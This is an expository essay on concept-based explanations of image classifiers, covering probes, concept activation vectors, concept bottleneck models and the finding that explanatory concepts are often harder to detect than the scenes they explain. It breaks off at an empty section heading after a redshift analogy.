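# When explanatory concepts are harder to detect than the predictions they explain

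## Explaining a prediction with concepts that must themselves be detected

Concept-based explanation methods explain a machine learning model's output by naming concepts, which are properties of the input that people can understand. For example, a neural network that sorts photographs by type of scene takes in pixels, computes millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, and returns a label such as "bedroom". A concept-based method relates the label to things like beds, lamps and curtains, and produces an explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed". Here "bedroom" is the prediction and "contains a bed" is the concept.

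In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give an explanation of this kind for a scene classifier, a weighted sum of 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and sky adds 1.3, while a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and a sofa 1.3. To find the weights, they ran the trained classifier on a probe dataset, a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts. They then fitted a logistic regression to reproduce the classifier's predictions from those labels, with a penalty that favours short explanations.

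The sum describes how the classifier behaves on those images, but it describes how the classifier works only if something inside the classifier responds to beds. Because the network receives only pixels, some component, called a concept detector, has to score whether a bed is present, whether it is part of the model or someone trains it afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that readers of these explanations tend to assume the model first learns "bed" and then uses it to predict "bedroom". That order is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. The detector may even score "bed" highly because the picture looks like a bedroom and bedrooms usually have beds, which would make the explanation circular.

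*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) sorts the methods by how concepts enter the model, how researchers obtain them, and what the explanation describes. The first criterion matters most for circularity. Either someone fits concept detectors to a finished model, or the designer builds them in.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect a concept from a model's internal activations (the numbers a layer of the network computes for an input). *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a probe that uses the activations of a translation model's first hidden layer to guess whether the input was English or French. Training adjusts only the probe, not the translation model, until the probe's error stops falling. If the layer carried no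 information about the language, the error would stay high.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the probe into a method of explanation. To study "bed", an analyst collects photographs of beds and a set of random photographs; some of their own experiments needed only about 30 images. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the beds, is the concept activation vector *v*. For each bedroom image *x* the analyst then computes

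S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations at that layer and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for "bedroom". If S(x) is positive, a small step in the bed direction raises the bedroom score. The final number, the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), is the share of bedroom images for which S(x) is positive. It counts signs only, so a score of 1 is compatible with a tiny effect.

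Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, yield a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removes meaningless directions, but it can keep a direction that represents something other than the intended concept. Photographs of beds mostly show bedrooms, so the boundary between them and random photographs may depend on pillows, lamps and wallpaper as much as on beds. A step in that direction would still raise the bedroom score in all 500 runs. Concept vectors do pick up such associations. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a vector trained on photographs of chief executives, the top three were pinstripes.

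### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) put the concepts inside the model. One part, g, turns the input x into concept scores, and another part, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). In one of their two applications, the model predicts the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray, using ten concepts that include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists had graded both the concepts and the severity.

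They trained these models in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept values and g learns separately. In the sequential version, f learns from the scores that g produces. The joint version minimises the errors of both parts at once, so the concept scores can shift in ways that help the final prediction. This can cause leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class beyond the true concept value. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418 for severity, against 0.441 for a standard network. Their concept errors were 0.54 and 0.53, against 0.68 for linear probes on the standard network. An ordinary network can therefore grade arthritis well without representing the radiologist's concepts in a form that a probe can easily recover.

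The design is attractive because it allows intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and recomputes the prediction. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that score and see whether the predicted severity changes. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value in the model, not anything in the patient. Swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it, and correcting the swelling score can still improve the prediction.

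The meaning of the intervention depends on whether the "bone spur" score tracks bone spurs. Koh and colleagues recommend checking concept accuracy on held-out data. They add in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. This caveat deserves more than a footnote, because even an ordinary collection of photographs, in which beds usually appear in bedrooms, is skewed enough to have this effect.

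### Present, encoded, readable, used

The explanation "bedroom because bed" combines four claims, none of which implies the next: the photograph contains a bed, the model's activations encode the bed, a probe can detect the bed from those activations, and the model uses the bed to predict "bedroom".

People can check whether the bed is present by looking at the photograph, but the model's activations may not encode it even when it is plainly visible. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes one source of noise in concept explanations, ambiguity in an image where the object is not clearly visible, from another, a lack of information about the concept in the model's representation. A user who sees only an unstable score cannot tell which source caused it.

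Researchers often assume that a model has not encoded a concept if a probe cannot read it. *FastCAV* (2025), following Kim and colleagues, takes poor separation by the linear classifier to mean that the model has not sufficiently learned the concept. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that this is a common interpretation of low probe performance. It is risky because a linear probe finds only what lies along a single direction. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point to functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true", which a network can compute in several ways that no linear transformation converts into one another. Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with data that stay encrypted. The calculation depends on the information in the data, but the numbers look like noise without the key.

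A more powerful probe would detect more concepts, but it may also make the opposite error by computing a property that the network itself never computes. Even a linear probe can make a simple version of this error. If "bedroom" lies along a clean direction in the activations, a probe trained on bed labels can learn that direction and perform well.

The step from showing that a concept can be read from a model's activations to showing that the model uses it has received the most scrutiny. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined whether a model relies on what probes recover from it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still warns that activations may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) show that information can be readable without being used, and used without being readable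 by their probes. They trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. The model keeps a separate block of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. They trained probes to read the count from these tokens, and separately copied tokens from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same tokens, yet copying a single token from a two-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is one small model on an artificial task, so the result shows that such mismatches occur but not how common they are.

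Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they examined a probe that detects whether statements are true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into many features and ranked these by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that were only aligned with the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

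Showing that a network uses a concept therefore takes separate evidence, usually from removing something and measuring how the prediction changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* with a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four, out of 512 in the layer, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off the twenty most important units cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed. This is good evidence that the network uses the units. The evidence that they stand for snow or trees is weaker, because each unit is named after the concept whose image regions it overlaps best. The "airplane" unit scored only 9%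 on the overlap measure, although it could separate photographs of aeroplanes from other photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

### Three senses of "salient"

Saying that an explanation should use salient concepts is ambiguous, because "salient" has three meanings in this literature and a concept can be salient in one sense but not in the others.

In the everyday sense, a thing is salient if it stands out to someone looking at the picture, as a bed that fills half the frame does and a light switch does not. This depends on the image and the viewer, not on a model.

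A feature can also be salient within a representation, meaning it accounts for much of the variance in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that classifies an easy linear feature and a hard nonlinear feature of its input, and gets both right on new data. In its second-to-last layer, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, so anyone who looks for the largest patterns there will find the easy feature and miss the hard one. Part of this gap comes from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrows it. A concept's small share of the variance is therefore poor evidence that the model computes it badly.

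The remaining sense applies to saliency maps, the heat maps that researchers lay over an image to mark the pixels behind a prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and plot its size, taking the largest value across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score most. If the map for "bedroom" is bright over the bed, those pixels matter to the score, but the map doesn't show whether the network has anything like a bed detector.

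The maps need careful interpretation even as guides to location. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the parameters of the model they were meant to explain. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that no one can annotate the true evidence for a prediction, because it is internal to the model and need not lie on the object. If a classifier relies on the object's surroundings, a faithful map will highlight them and look misplaced.

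These reservations apply to *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), which tested six kinds of bottleneck model on Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with outlined object parts. Five of the six detected the concepts with 96% or 97% accuracy. But in heat maps drawn for each concept, only 5% to 10% of the heat fell inside the correct part, whichever of three methods was used. Many of the parts are small, and a map spread evenly over the image would also put little heat in a small region, so the low figure shows that the evidence is diffuse but not where it comes from. On bird photographs, 26% to 40% of the heat fell in the right place with one method and 53% to 68% with another. The maps give reason to doubt the high accuracies on Pascal-Part.

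### A bed detector that only detects bedrooms

The calculation needs five standard measures, given here for beds.

- The base rate is the share of all images that contain a bed.
- Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector labels correctly.
- Precision is the share of images labelled "bed" that do contain one.
- Recall is the share of images with a bed that the detector labels "bed".
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image with a bed gets a higher score than a random image without one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

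In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 200 show bedrooms. Beds appear in 180 of the bedrooms (90%) and in 40 of the 800 other scenes (5%), such as hospital wards or furniture shops. That leaves 20 bedrooms and 760 other scenes without a bed. The base rate of beds is 22%.

Suppose a "bed detector" contains no information about beds but recognises bedrooms perfectly, and outputs "bed" for every bedroom and "no bed" for everything else. It is right about the 180 bedrooms with beds and the 760 other scenes without them, so its accuracy is 94%. Of the 200 images it labels "bed", 180 contain one, so its precision is 90%. It correctly labels 180 of the 220 images with beds, so its recall is 82%. Its AUC is the average of that recall and the 97.4% of bedless images it labels correctly, or about 0.90.

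For comparison, a hypothetical detector that does respond to beds finds 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of images without one. Both rates are the same in every kind of scene.

| Measure | Detector that copies "bedroom" | Detector that responds to beds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 94% | 92% |
| Precision, all images | 90% | 82% |
| Recall, all images | 82% | 80% |
| AUC, all images | 0.90 | 0.88 |
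| AUC, bedrooms only | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| AUC, other scenes only | 0.50 | 0.88 |

On the whole collection, the copying detector scores better on every measure. A researcher relying on the usual validation figures would therefore choose the detector that does not detect beds, and an explanation built on it would only restate that the image is a bedroom. The problem appears only within a class. The copying detector gives every bedroom the same score, so it cannot rank bedrooms with beds above those without, and its AUC among bedrooms is exactly 0.5.

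Concepts therefore need testing within a class as well as across the whole dataset. This means taking images of a single class, some with the concept and some without, and measuring whether the detector tells them apart. The choice of measure also matters. Among the 200 bedrooms, the copying detector still has 90% accuracy, 90% precision and 100% recall because nearly all of them have beds. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it shows that the detector fails to separate bedrooms with beds from those without.

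The test needs a class in which the concept varies, and the informative cases are the rare ones. With only 20 bedless bedrooms, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.07, so a measured value of 0.6 would be weak evidence that the detector recognizes beds. Even a high AUC would not be conclusive, because bedrooms without beds may be half-empty rooms under renovation, which a detector could identify by their bare floors.

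A cleaner experiment keeps the class fixed and changes only the concept. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *SUB*, generating 38,400 synthetic photographs of 33 bird species, each with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A vision-language model and human annotators helped to remove images where the change had failed. In one example, a bottleneck model gave the altered blue jay exactly the same concepts as ordinary blue jays, including the blue crown. Alshami and colleagues ran six bottleneck models on these images, and the models scored between 28% and 34% at detecting the new attribute, which is below chance.

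Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer concepts from the predicted class. Scores below chance suggest that the models systematically predict the attributes a species normally has, as they would if they copied them from the class. Unfamiliar synthetic images could explain some of the failure, since a yellow-crowned blue jay is unlike anything in the training data, but confusion alone should push the scores towards chance.

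The same idea can guide the training of a detector. Kim and colleagues let the analyst choose the counterexamples for a concept vector, so the analyst could use bedrooms without beds instead of random photographs. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a more general method for measuring how much usable information a representation adds beyond a baseline. With the class label as the baseline, the method would measure how much usable information about beds the activations add once the scene is known.

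### Weak detection and borrowed detection

Explaining a "bedroom" prediction with the concept "bed" can go wrong in two ways. The bed may be harder to detect than the bedroom, so that even the best available bed detector performs worse than the classifier whose prediction it is supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this happens often in scene recognition. The bed score may also come from the bedroom score, as in the copying detector.

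Copying and poor overall accuracy can each occur without the other. The copying detector has excellent overall figures. A detector that finds 40% of beds and raises false alarms on 5% of other images, in every kind of scene, has an AUC of only 0.68. But its AUC is the same within bedrooms, and whatever it contributes to an explanation concerns beds.

An explanation can be true even when each of its concepts is hard to detect, because a classifier can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose ten object scores each separate bedrooms from other scenes with an AUC of 0.70. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, their sum separates bedrooms with an AUC of about 0.95. Objects in real rooms are far from independent, so the gain in practice would be smaller. Still, "bedroom" can be easier to detect than any of the objects the model uses to predict it.

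The two problems are nonetheless connected. When a concept is hard to detect directly but the class is easy to detect, the class is the best clue to the concept, so training a detector to reduce its error will push it to rely on the class. Poor detectability is therefore a reason to run the within-class test, even when the detector's overall score is high.

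## Scene recognition: rooms explained by the objects in them

The explanation of "bedroom" by its bed comes from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who also compared the scene classifier's scores with those of detectors for the objects that explanations mention. The objects were usually harder to detect than the scenes, often by a wide margin.

The classifier is a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. It was trained on Places365, about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The concepts come from Broden, a dataset that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017) to find out what individual neurons in vision networks respond to. Broden combines four older datasets and has labels for nearly 1,200 objects, object parts, colours, textures and scenes.

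Places365 has no labels for beds or lamps, so Ramaswamy and colleagues trained separate concept detectors. They ran photographs from ADE20k, one of the four datasets in Broden, through another ResNet18 trained on ImageNet's object categories. For each photograph, they kept the 512 activations in the layer before the output. They fitted one logistic regression for every concept with more than ten positive examples. Each regression turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the concept is present.

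### Comparing rare scenes with common objects

A wall appears in a large share of indoor photographs and a pool table in very few. If all scenes are equally common, each has a base rate of 1/365. These differences make ordinary precision misleading, because precision depends on the base rate π as well as on the true positive rate T (the recall) and the false positive rate F:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

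Suppose a detector finds 80% of the positive images and raises a false alarm on 2% of the negative ones. Its precision is 91% at a base rate of 20%, but 10% at a base rate of 1/365, because there are then so many negative images that false alarms outnumber correct detections nine to one.

The remedy is to compute precision for every label at the same π. *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) introduced this normalisation for programs that draw boxes around objects. Its test set contained 4,528 examples of people and 244 of cows. One detector seemed to find people more easily than cows, with average precisions of 0.41 and 0.21, but at a common base rate the order reversed, with 0.21 for people and 0.31 for cows.

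Average precision also avoids having to choose a threshold. For each positive image, one treats as detections all images that score at least as high, and computes the precision. The average of these values is 100% if all positive images rank above all negative ones, and roughly equals the base rate if the ranking is random. Ramaswamy and colleagues set the base rate to 1/365 for the Broden concepts and the scenes. They repeated the comparison with a base rate of 1/200 on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 attributes such as wing colour.

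| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

A score of 7.6% is low, but well above the 0.3% or so that a random ranking would get. If the scores of positive and negative images follow normal distributions of equal spread, a normalised average precision of 7.6% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.89, and 37.5% to about 0.97. The median concept detector is therefore fairly good, but most of its detections would still be false alarms when the concept appears in only one photograph in 365. At that base rate, a detector needs a false positive rate of at most 0.22% to find 80% of the positives with 50% precision.

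This strictness makes sense for a classifier that has to pick one scene out of 365. It makes less sense for a concept like "wall", because walls appear in far more than one photograph in 365. Normalised average precision allows a fair comparison between labels, but it does not measure how well a detector performs at the concept's actual frequency.

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed their terminology between versions of the paper but kept the same experiment. The first preprint had "concept salience" in its subtitle, and in it they argued that explanations should use only "visually salient" concepts. In the version published at CVPR in 2023, they used "learnability" instead. This is the better word because they measured how well a linear model detects a concept in new photographs, which is not salience in any of its usual senses.

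### Ten scenes and their concepts

The medians don't show whether explanations happen to use the easier concepts. To find out, Ramaswamy and colleagues examined the concepts chosen by Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method from *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018).

In a network like ResNet18, the last layer computes the score for "bathroom" by multiplying the activations *a* by a vector of weights *w*. A linear detector for "toilet" has a weight vector of its own, *q*₁, and so do the detectors for "shower" and every other concept. The method rewrites the class's vector as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder *r*:

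w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

It adds concepts one at a time, choosing those that leave the smallest remainder. Multiplying both sides by the activations of a photograph gives

w·a = s₁(q₁·a) + s₂(q₂·a) + … + r·a

The term q₁·a is the toilet detector's score for that photograph, so the bathroom score becomes a weighted sum of detector scores plus an unexplained part. This method can be only as good as its detectors, whereas the logistic regression behind the bedroom example used human labels and needed no detectors. The equation holds for any vectors, since the remainder makes up the difference, so it isn't evidence that *q*₁ stands for toilets. The selection rule also carries a risk, because a "toilet" vector that had simply copied "bathroom" would match *w* perfectly, and the method would choose it first.

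Ramaswamy and colleagues took the five concepts with the largest coefficients for each of ten randomly chosen scenes and looked up how learnable each concept was. Learnability is given as normalised average precision, in per cent.

| Scene | Concepts easier to detect than the scene | Concepts harder to detect than the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Performance arena (38.8) | tennis court 74.0, grandstand 44.4, ice rink 40.7 | valley 19.0, stage 11.9 |
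| Art gallery (27.4) | binder 42.6 | drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Bathroom (43.3) | none | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kasbah (50.2) | ruins 64.3 | desert 17.3, arch 16.2, dirt track 8.9, bottle rack 4.2 |
| Kitchen (33.9) | none | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Lock chamber (36.5) | water wheel 47.4, dam 43.7 | boat 16.1, embankment 4.8, footbridge 4.1 |
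| Pasture (19.2) | cow 63.7, leaf 21.1 | valley 19.0, field 6.8, slope 4.1 |
| Physics laboratory (17.1) | computer 25.4 | machine 4.5, monitor 3.3, bicycle 1.7, sewing machine 1.5 |
| Indoor store (20.4) | shanties 72.5 | patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9 | ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Of the 50 concepts, 36 are harder to detect than the scene they help explain. Every scene has at least one such concept, and for bathroom and kitchen all five are. The bathroom explanation is otherwise the most sensible in the table, since a person asked what makes a room a bathroom might well name the toilet, the shower and the bathtub. But only the toilet's score comes close to the bathroom's.

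The concepts that are easy to detect are often odd. "Shanties" scores 72.5 and is by far the most learnable concept in the explanation of an indoor store, although shacks have little to do with shops. An art gallery has paintings, drawings and sculptures, but the only concept easier to detect than the gallery itself is "binder". A concept can therefore be easy to detect without being relevant, so the advice to use only concepts more learnable than the class has limited value on its own.

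Some of the comparisons are too close to support a conclusion. Valley scores 19.0 against 19.2 for pasture, and ride scores 38.0 against 38.3 for water park. With differences this small, a new sample of photographs could move a concept from one column to the other.

### Why the concept scores may be too low

The scene classifier and the concept detectors were trained very differently. All of the classifier's layers were trained, using thousands of examples of most scenes. For the detectors, only a final set of weights was trained, on features that another network had learned for another purpose, and some detectors had barely more than ten positive examples in total.

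Ramaswamy and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, so the choice of ImageNet features is unlikely to have produced the gap. The Places365 test also comes closer to the question of interest, which is what a scene classifier's own activations contain. But the features were fixed in both versions, and neither network had to learn to recognize screen doors for its original task. For the birds, too, the 2.3% comes from linear models on ImageNet features, whereas the 65.9% comes from a concept bottleneck model trained on the species. That model's own concept detectors might well have scored higher than the linear models.

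A shortage of positive examples is a problem in both training and testing. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe splitting their probe datasets into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. A concept with 11 positive photographs therefore has about seven for learning 512 weights and two for testing. With two test examples, the score is very unstable. The normalised average precision is 100% if both rank at the top of roughly 3,900 test photographs, but it falls to 59% if one of them drops to fiftieth place. Extreme scores for rare concepts, whether high like "shanties" or low like "sewing machine", could owe a good deal to chance.

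In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for Broden objects on the activations of a ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet18. The accuracy of ordinary probes rose steadily as the number of positive examples increased from 10 to 250. The study included only concepts that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area. Under these easier conditions, with 50 positive and 50 negative training images, accuracy averaged over 80% on test sets where half the images contained the concept.

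Small objects are a separate difficulty. Hoiem and colleagues found that size was the best single predictor of whether their detectors found an object. For aeroplanes, one detector's normalised score was 0.02 on the smallest tenth and 0.76 on large ones. Those detectors predate the success of deep learning and had to locate each object as well as name it, so the numbers do not carry over to logistic regressions on whole images. Small objects are probably still harder for these regressions, because the last layer of a ResNet18 averages its features over the entire picture, and a cup that occupies a thousandth of the picture contributes very little to the average. Scene labels do not have this problem because they apply to the whole picture.

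Missing labels may matter most, because the normalised measure penalises false alarms heavily. Every Places365 photograph has one scene label, but an annotator of objects has to notice every box, light switch and cup. If annotators overlooked the object in 1 of every 200 photographs counted as negative, a perfect detector's correct responses to those photographs would count as false alarms. At a base rate of 1/365, its normalised average precision would be 35%, slightly below the median for scenes. If annotators overlooked the object in 3.3% of the supposed negatives, the perfect detector would score 7.6%, exactly the median for concepts. Annotators could easily overlook cups that often, though probably not roller coasters.

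A fairer test would train scene detectors on the same fixed features and the same ADE20k photographs, which also have scene labels, and give each scene as many positive examples as the objects have. The gap would probably shrink. The published medians are therefore weak evidence that beds are intrinsically harder for a network to recognise than bedrooms, but they are stronger evidence about explanations in practice, because the explanation methods depend on the same scarce labels and train the same kind of linear detector.

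### Why they may also be too high

Other errors have the opposite effect. A toilet detector's score improves when it ranks pictures of toilets highly, even if it does so because they show tiles and a washbasin. The score of 39.9 for toilets is close to the 43.3 for bathrooms, which could mean that toilets are easy to recognise or that the toilet detector mostly recognises bathrooms. Only a test using only pictures of bathrooms could distinguish between these explanations.

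Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much such surroundings can contribute. For a concept such as "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe. They then collected 50 photographs without a horse that the probe had wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second probe to tell these from ordinary photographs without horses. The second probe never saw a training image labelled as containing a horse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested both probes on photographs with and without the concept, and averaged over 148 concepts. The ordinary probes reached 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes reached 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The directions that the two kinds of probe had learned were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

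Some of the 50 photographs may have contained horses that annotators missed, which would make the second probe look better than it is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran another experiment that does not have this weakness. They cut the objects out of the test photographs and placed them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The pasted objects look artificial, which may have confused the network, but probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. This suggests that the activations still contained usable information about the pasted objects and that the ordinary probes had relied mainly on something other than the objects.

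The detectors of Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned from whole photographs, so the same cues were available to them. If much of their performance also came from the background, the objects themselves are even harder to detect than the medians suggest. Missing labels affect cups and boxes most, while helpful backgrounds affect toilets and stoves most, so one can't calculate how far the two biases cancel.

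### The same classifier, explained from other photographs

Explanations also depend on which photographs the analyst uses to produce them. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each of three methods to explain the Places365 classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images in Pascal, another part of Broden.

The simplest method was the logistic regression from the bedroom example. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. "Bed" ranked first for "bedroom" with both datasets, but the other four of the top five concepts all changed.

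Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A regression can give weight only to concepts that vary in its data, and if dogs happen to appear in the cornfield images, it will give weight to dogs when explaining the label "cornfield".

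The second method was Network Dissection, which names neurons by their overlap with labelled image regions. Of the 123 neurons that received a name from both datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the main text that 60 received very different names, while the appendix gives the number as 69, or 56%. Neuron 239, for example, was named a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. The count depends on which names one considers very different, and the appendix total includes two neurons whose names changed from "car" to "bus".

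Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so both names could be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether each of the 69 neurons also overlapped with its other name. Only seven passed the usual threshold for both, and they conclude that such mixed neurons do not account for the result. This check is weaker than it appears because the two datasets use different names for some objects. The ADE20k labels for a bus and an aeroplane are "autobus" and "plane", and all 13 neurons labelled "bus" or "airplane" using Pascal have a listed overlap of exactly zero with that name in ADE20k. A neuron that responded to both tents and buses would fail the check because of this mismatch.

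For the third method, concept activation vectors, the researchers used ADE20k and Pascal to train two vectors, one per dataset, for each of 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images in both. All the vectors detect their concept reasonably well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.087. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", at 0.27. The pair for "rock" had a similarity of −0.02, although its vectors had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.83.

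Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so most of these pairs are only a little more alike than chance. The pairs can differ this much because a limited number of images can be separated in many ways in so large a space. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that in their network, which has far more activations than they had training images, a linear probe could separate the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts. Such data do not determine a single direction. A probe's weights also cancel out irrelevant variation, so if that variation differs between datasets, the weights will too, even when the network responds to rocks in the same way.

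Either case is a serious problem for an explanation, because two vectors at right angles can give unrelated TCAV scores, and a high AUC for each vector does not show which score to believe.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it to reproduce the classifier's own predictions on the probe dataset. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. In the bird experiment, where the training and probe images come from the same collection, it matched 89.3%. The researchers call these figures a strict upper bound on how much of the model a concept-based explanation can account for. But the original last layer would match 100%, so the bound applies to what one can learn from a given probe dataset. Pascal's training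 portion has about 17 images per scene on average, and the retrained layer might do better with more images of the same kind.

Later work supports the view that the choice of images matters. *CoProNN* (2024) applied ready-made Broden concepts to animal classes from ImageNet. The images for "striped" showed tiger and fish stripes, but those for "dotted" and "chequered" showed clothes and materials or came from drawing software. The concepts did not capture what was relevant to the animals. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists dependence on datasets as an open problem for language models. The problem also affects methods that discover concepts without labels, because a concept missing from the sample cannot appear in the explanation. One proposed remedy is to start with a small dataset and keep adding inputs that are likely to involve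 new concepts.

### How many concepts people can use

A person who reads an explanation also has to detect its concepts. To check the prediction "bedroom" against a sum of 37 terms, they must look for 37 things in the photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to test how well people do this.

Each participant saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked the ones that were present. The screen showed explanations for four scenes and updated their scores as the participant marked concepts. The participant then guessed which of the four scenes the classifier had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

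| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct prediction of the classifier's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

People took longer and missed more objects when the lists were longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues had chosen photographs in which the scene predicted by the classifier would always score highest if the objects were marked correctly. With the participants' actual marks, that scene scored highest only about 64% of the time, so mistakes in recognising objects carried over into the explanation. The advantage over example images, 64.8% against 60.0%, is too small to distinguish from chance. With 25 participants in each group and the reported spread, the standard error of the difference is nearly 8 percentage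 points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues base their upper limit of 32 concepts mainly on participants' preferences. They showed participants how many of the classifier's predictions explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts get right, and asked which one they would choose. 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Because the options doubled at each step, the data cannot distinguish a limit of 32 from one of 45. Developers searching for a fault might also accept longer lists than these participants did. The recognition results, however, support a limit below 32, because people already missed more than a quarter of the concepts when they had to look for only eight.

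## Redshift: explaining what is easy to observe by what is hard to observe

The bathroom in the last section was easier to detect than the toilet, shower and bathtub that explained it. Many good scientific explanations have the same feature. When a galaxy moves away from us, its light shifts to longer, redder wavelengths. Astronomers can measure this redshift in the galaxy's spectrum, but they cannot watch the galaxy recede. The recession explains the redshift, and the redshift is essential evidence for the recession. Philosopher Peter Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* uses this example and finds nothing vicious in the circularity. If Lipton is right, an explanation does not fail merely because its terms are harder to detect than what they explain.

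### Self-evidencing explanations

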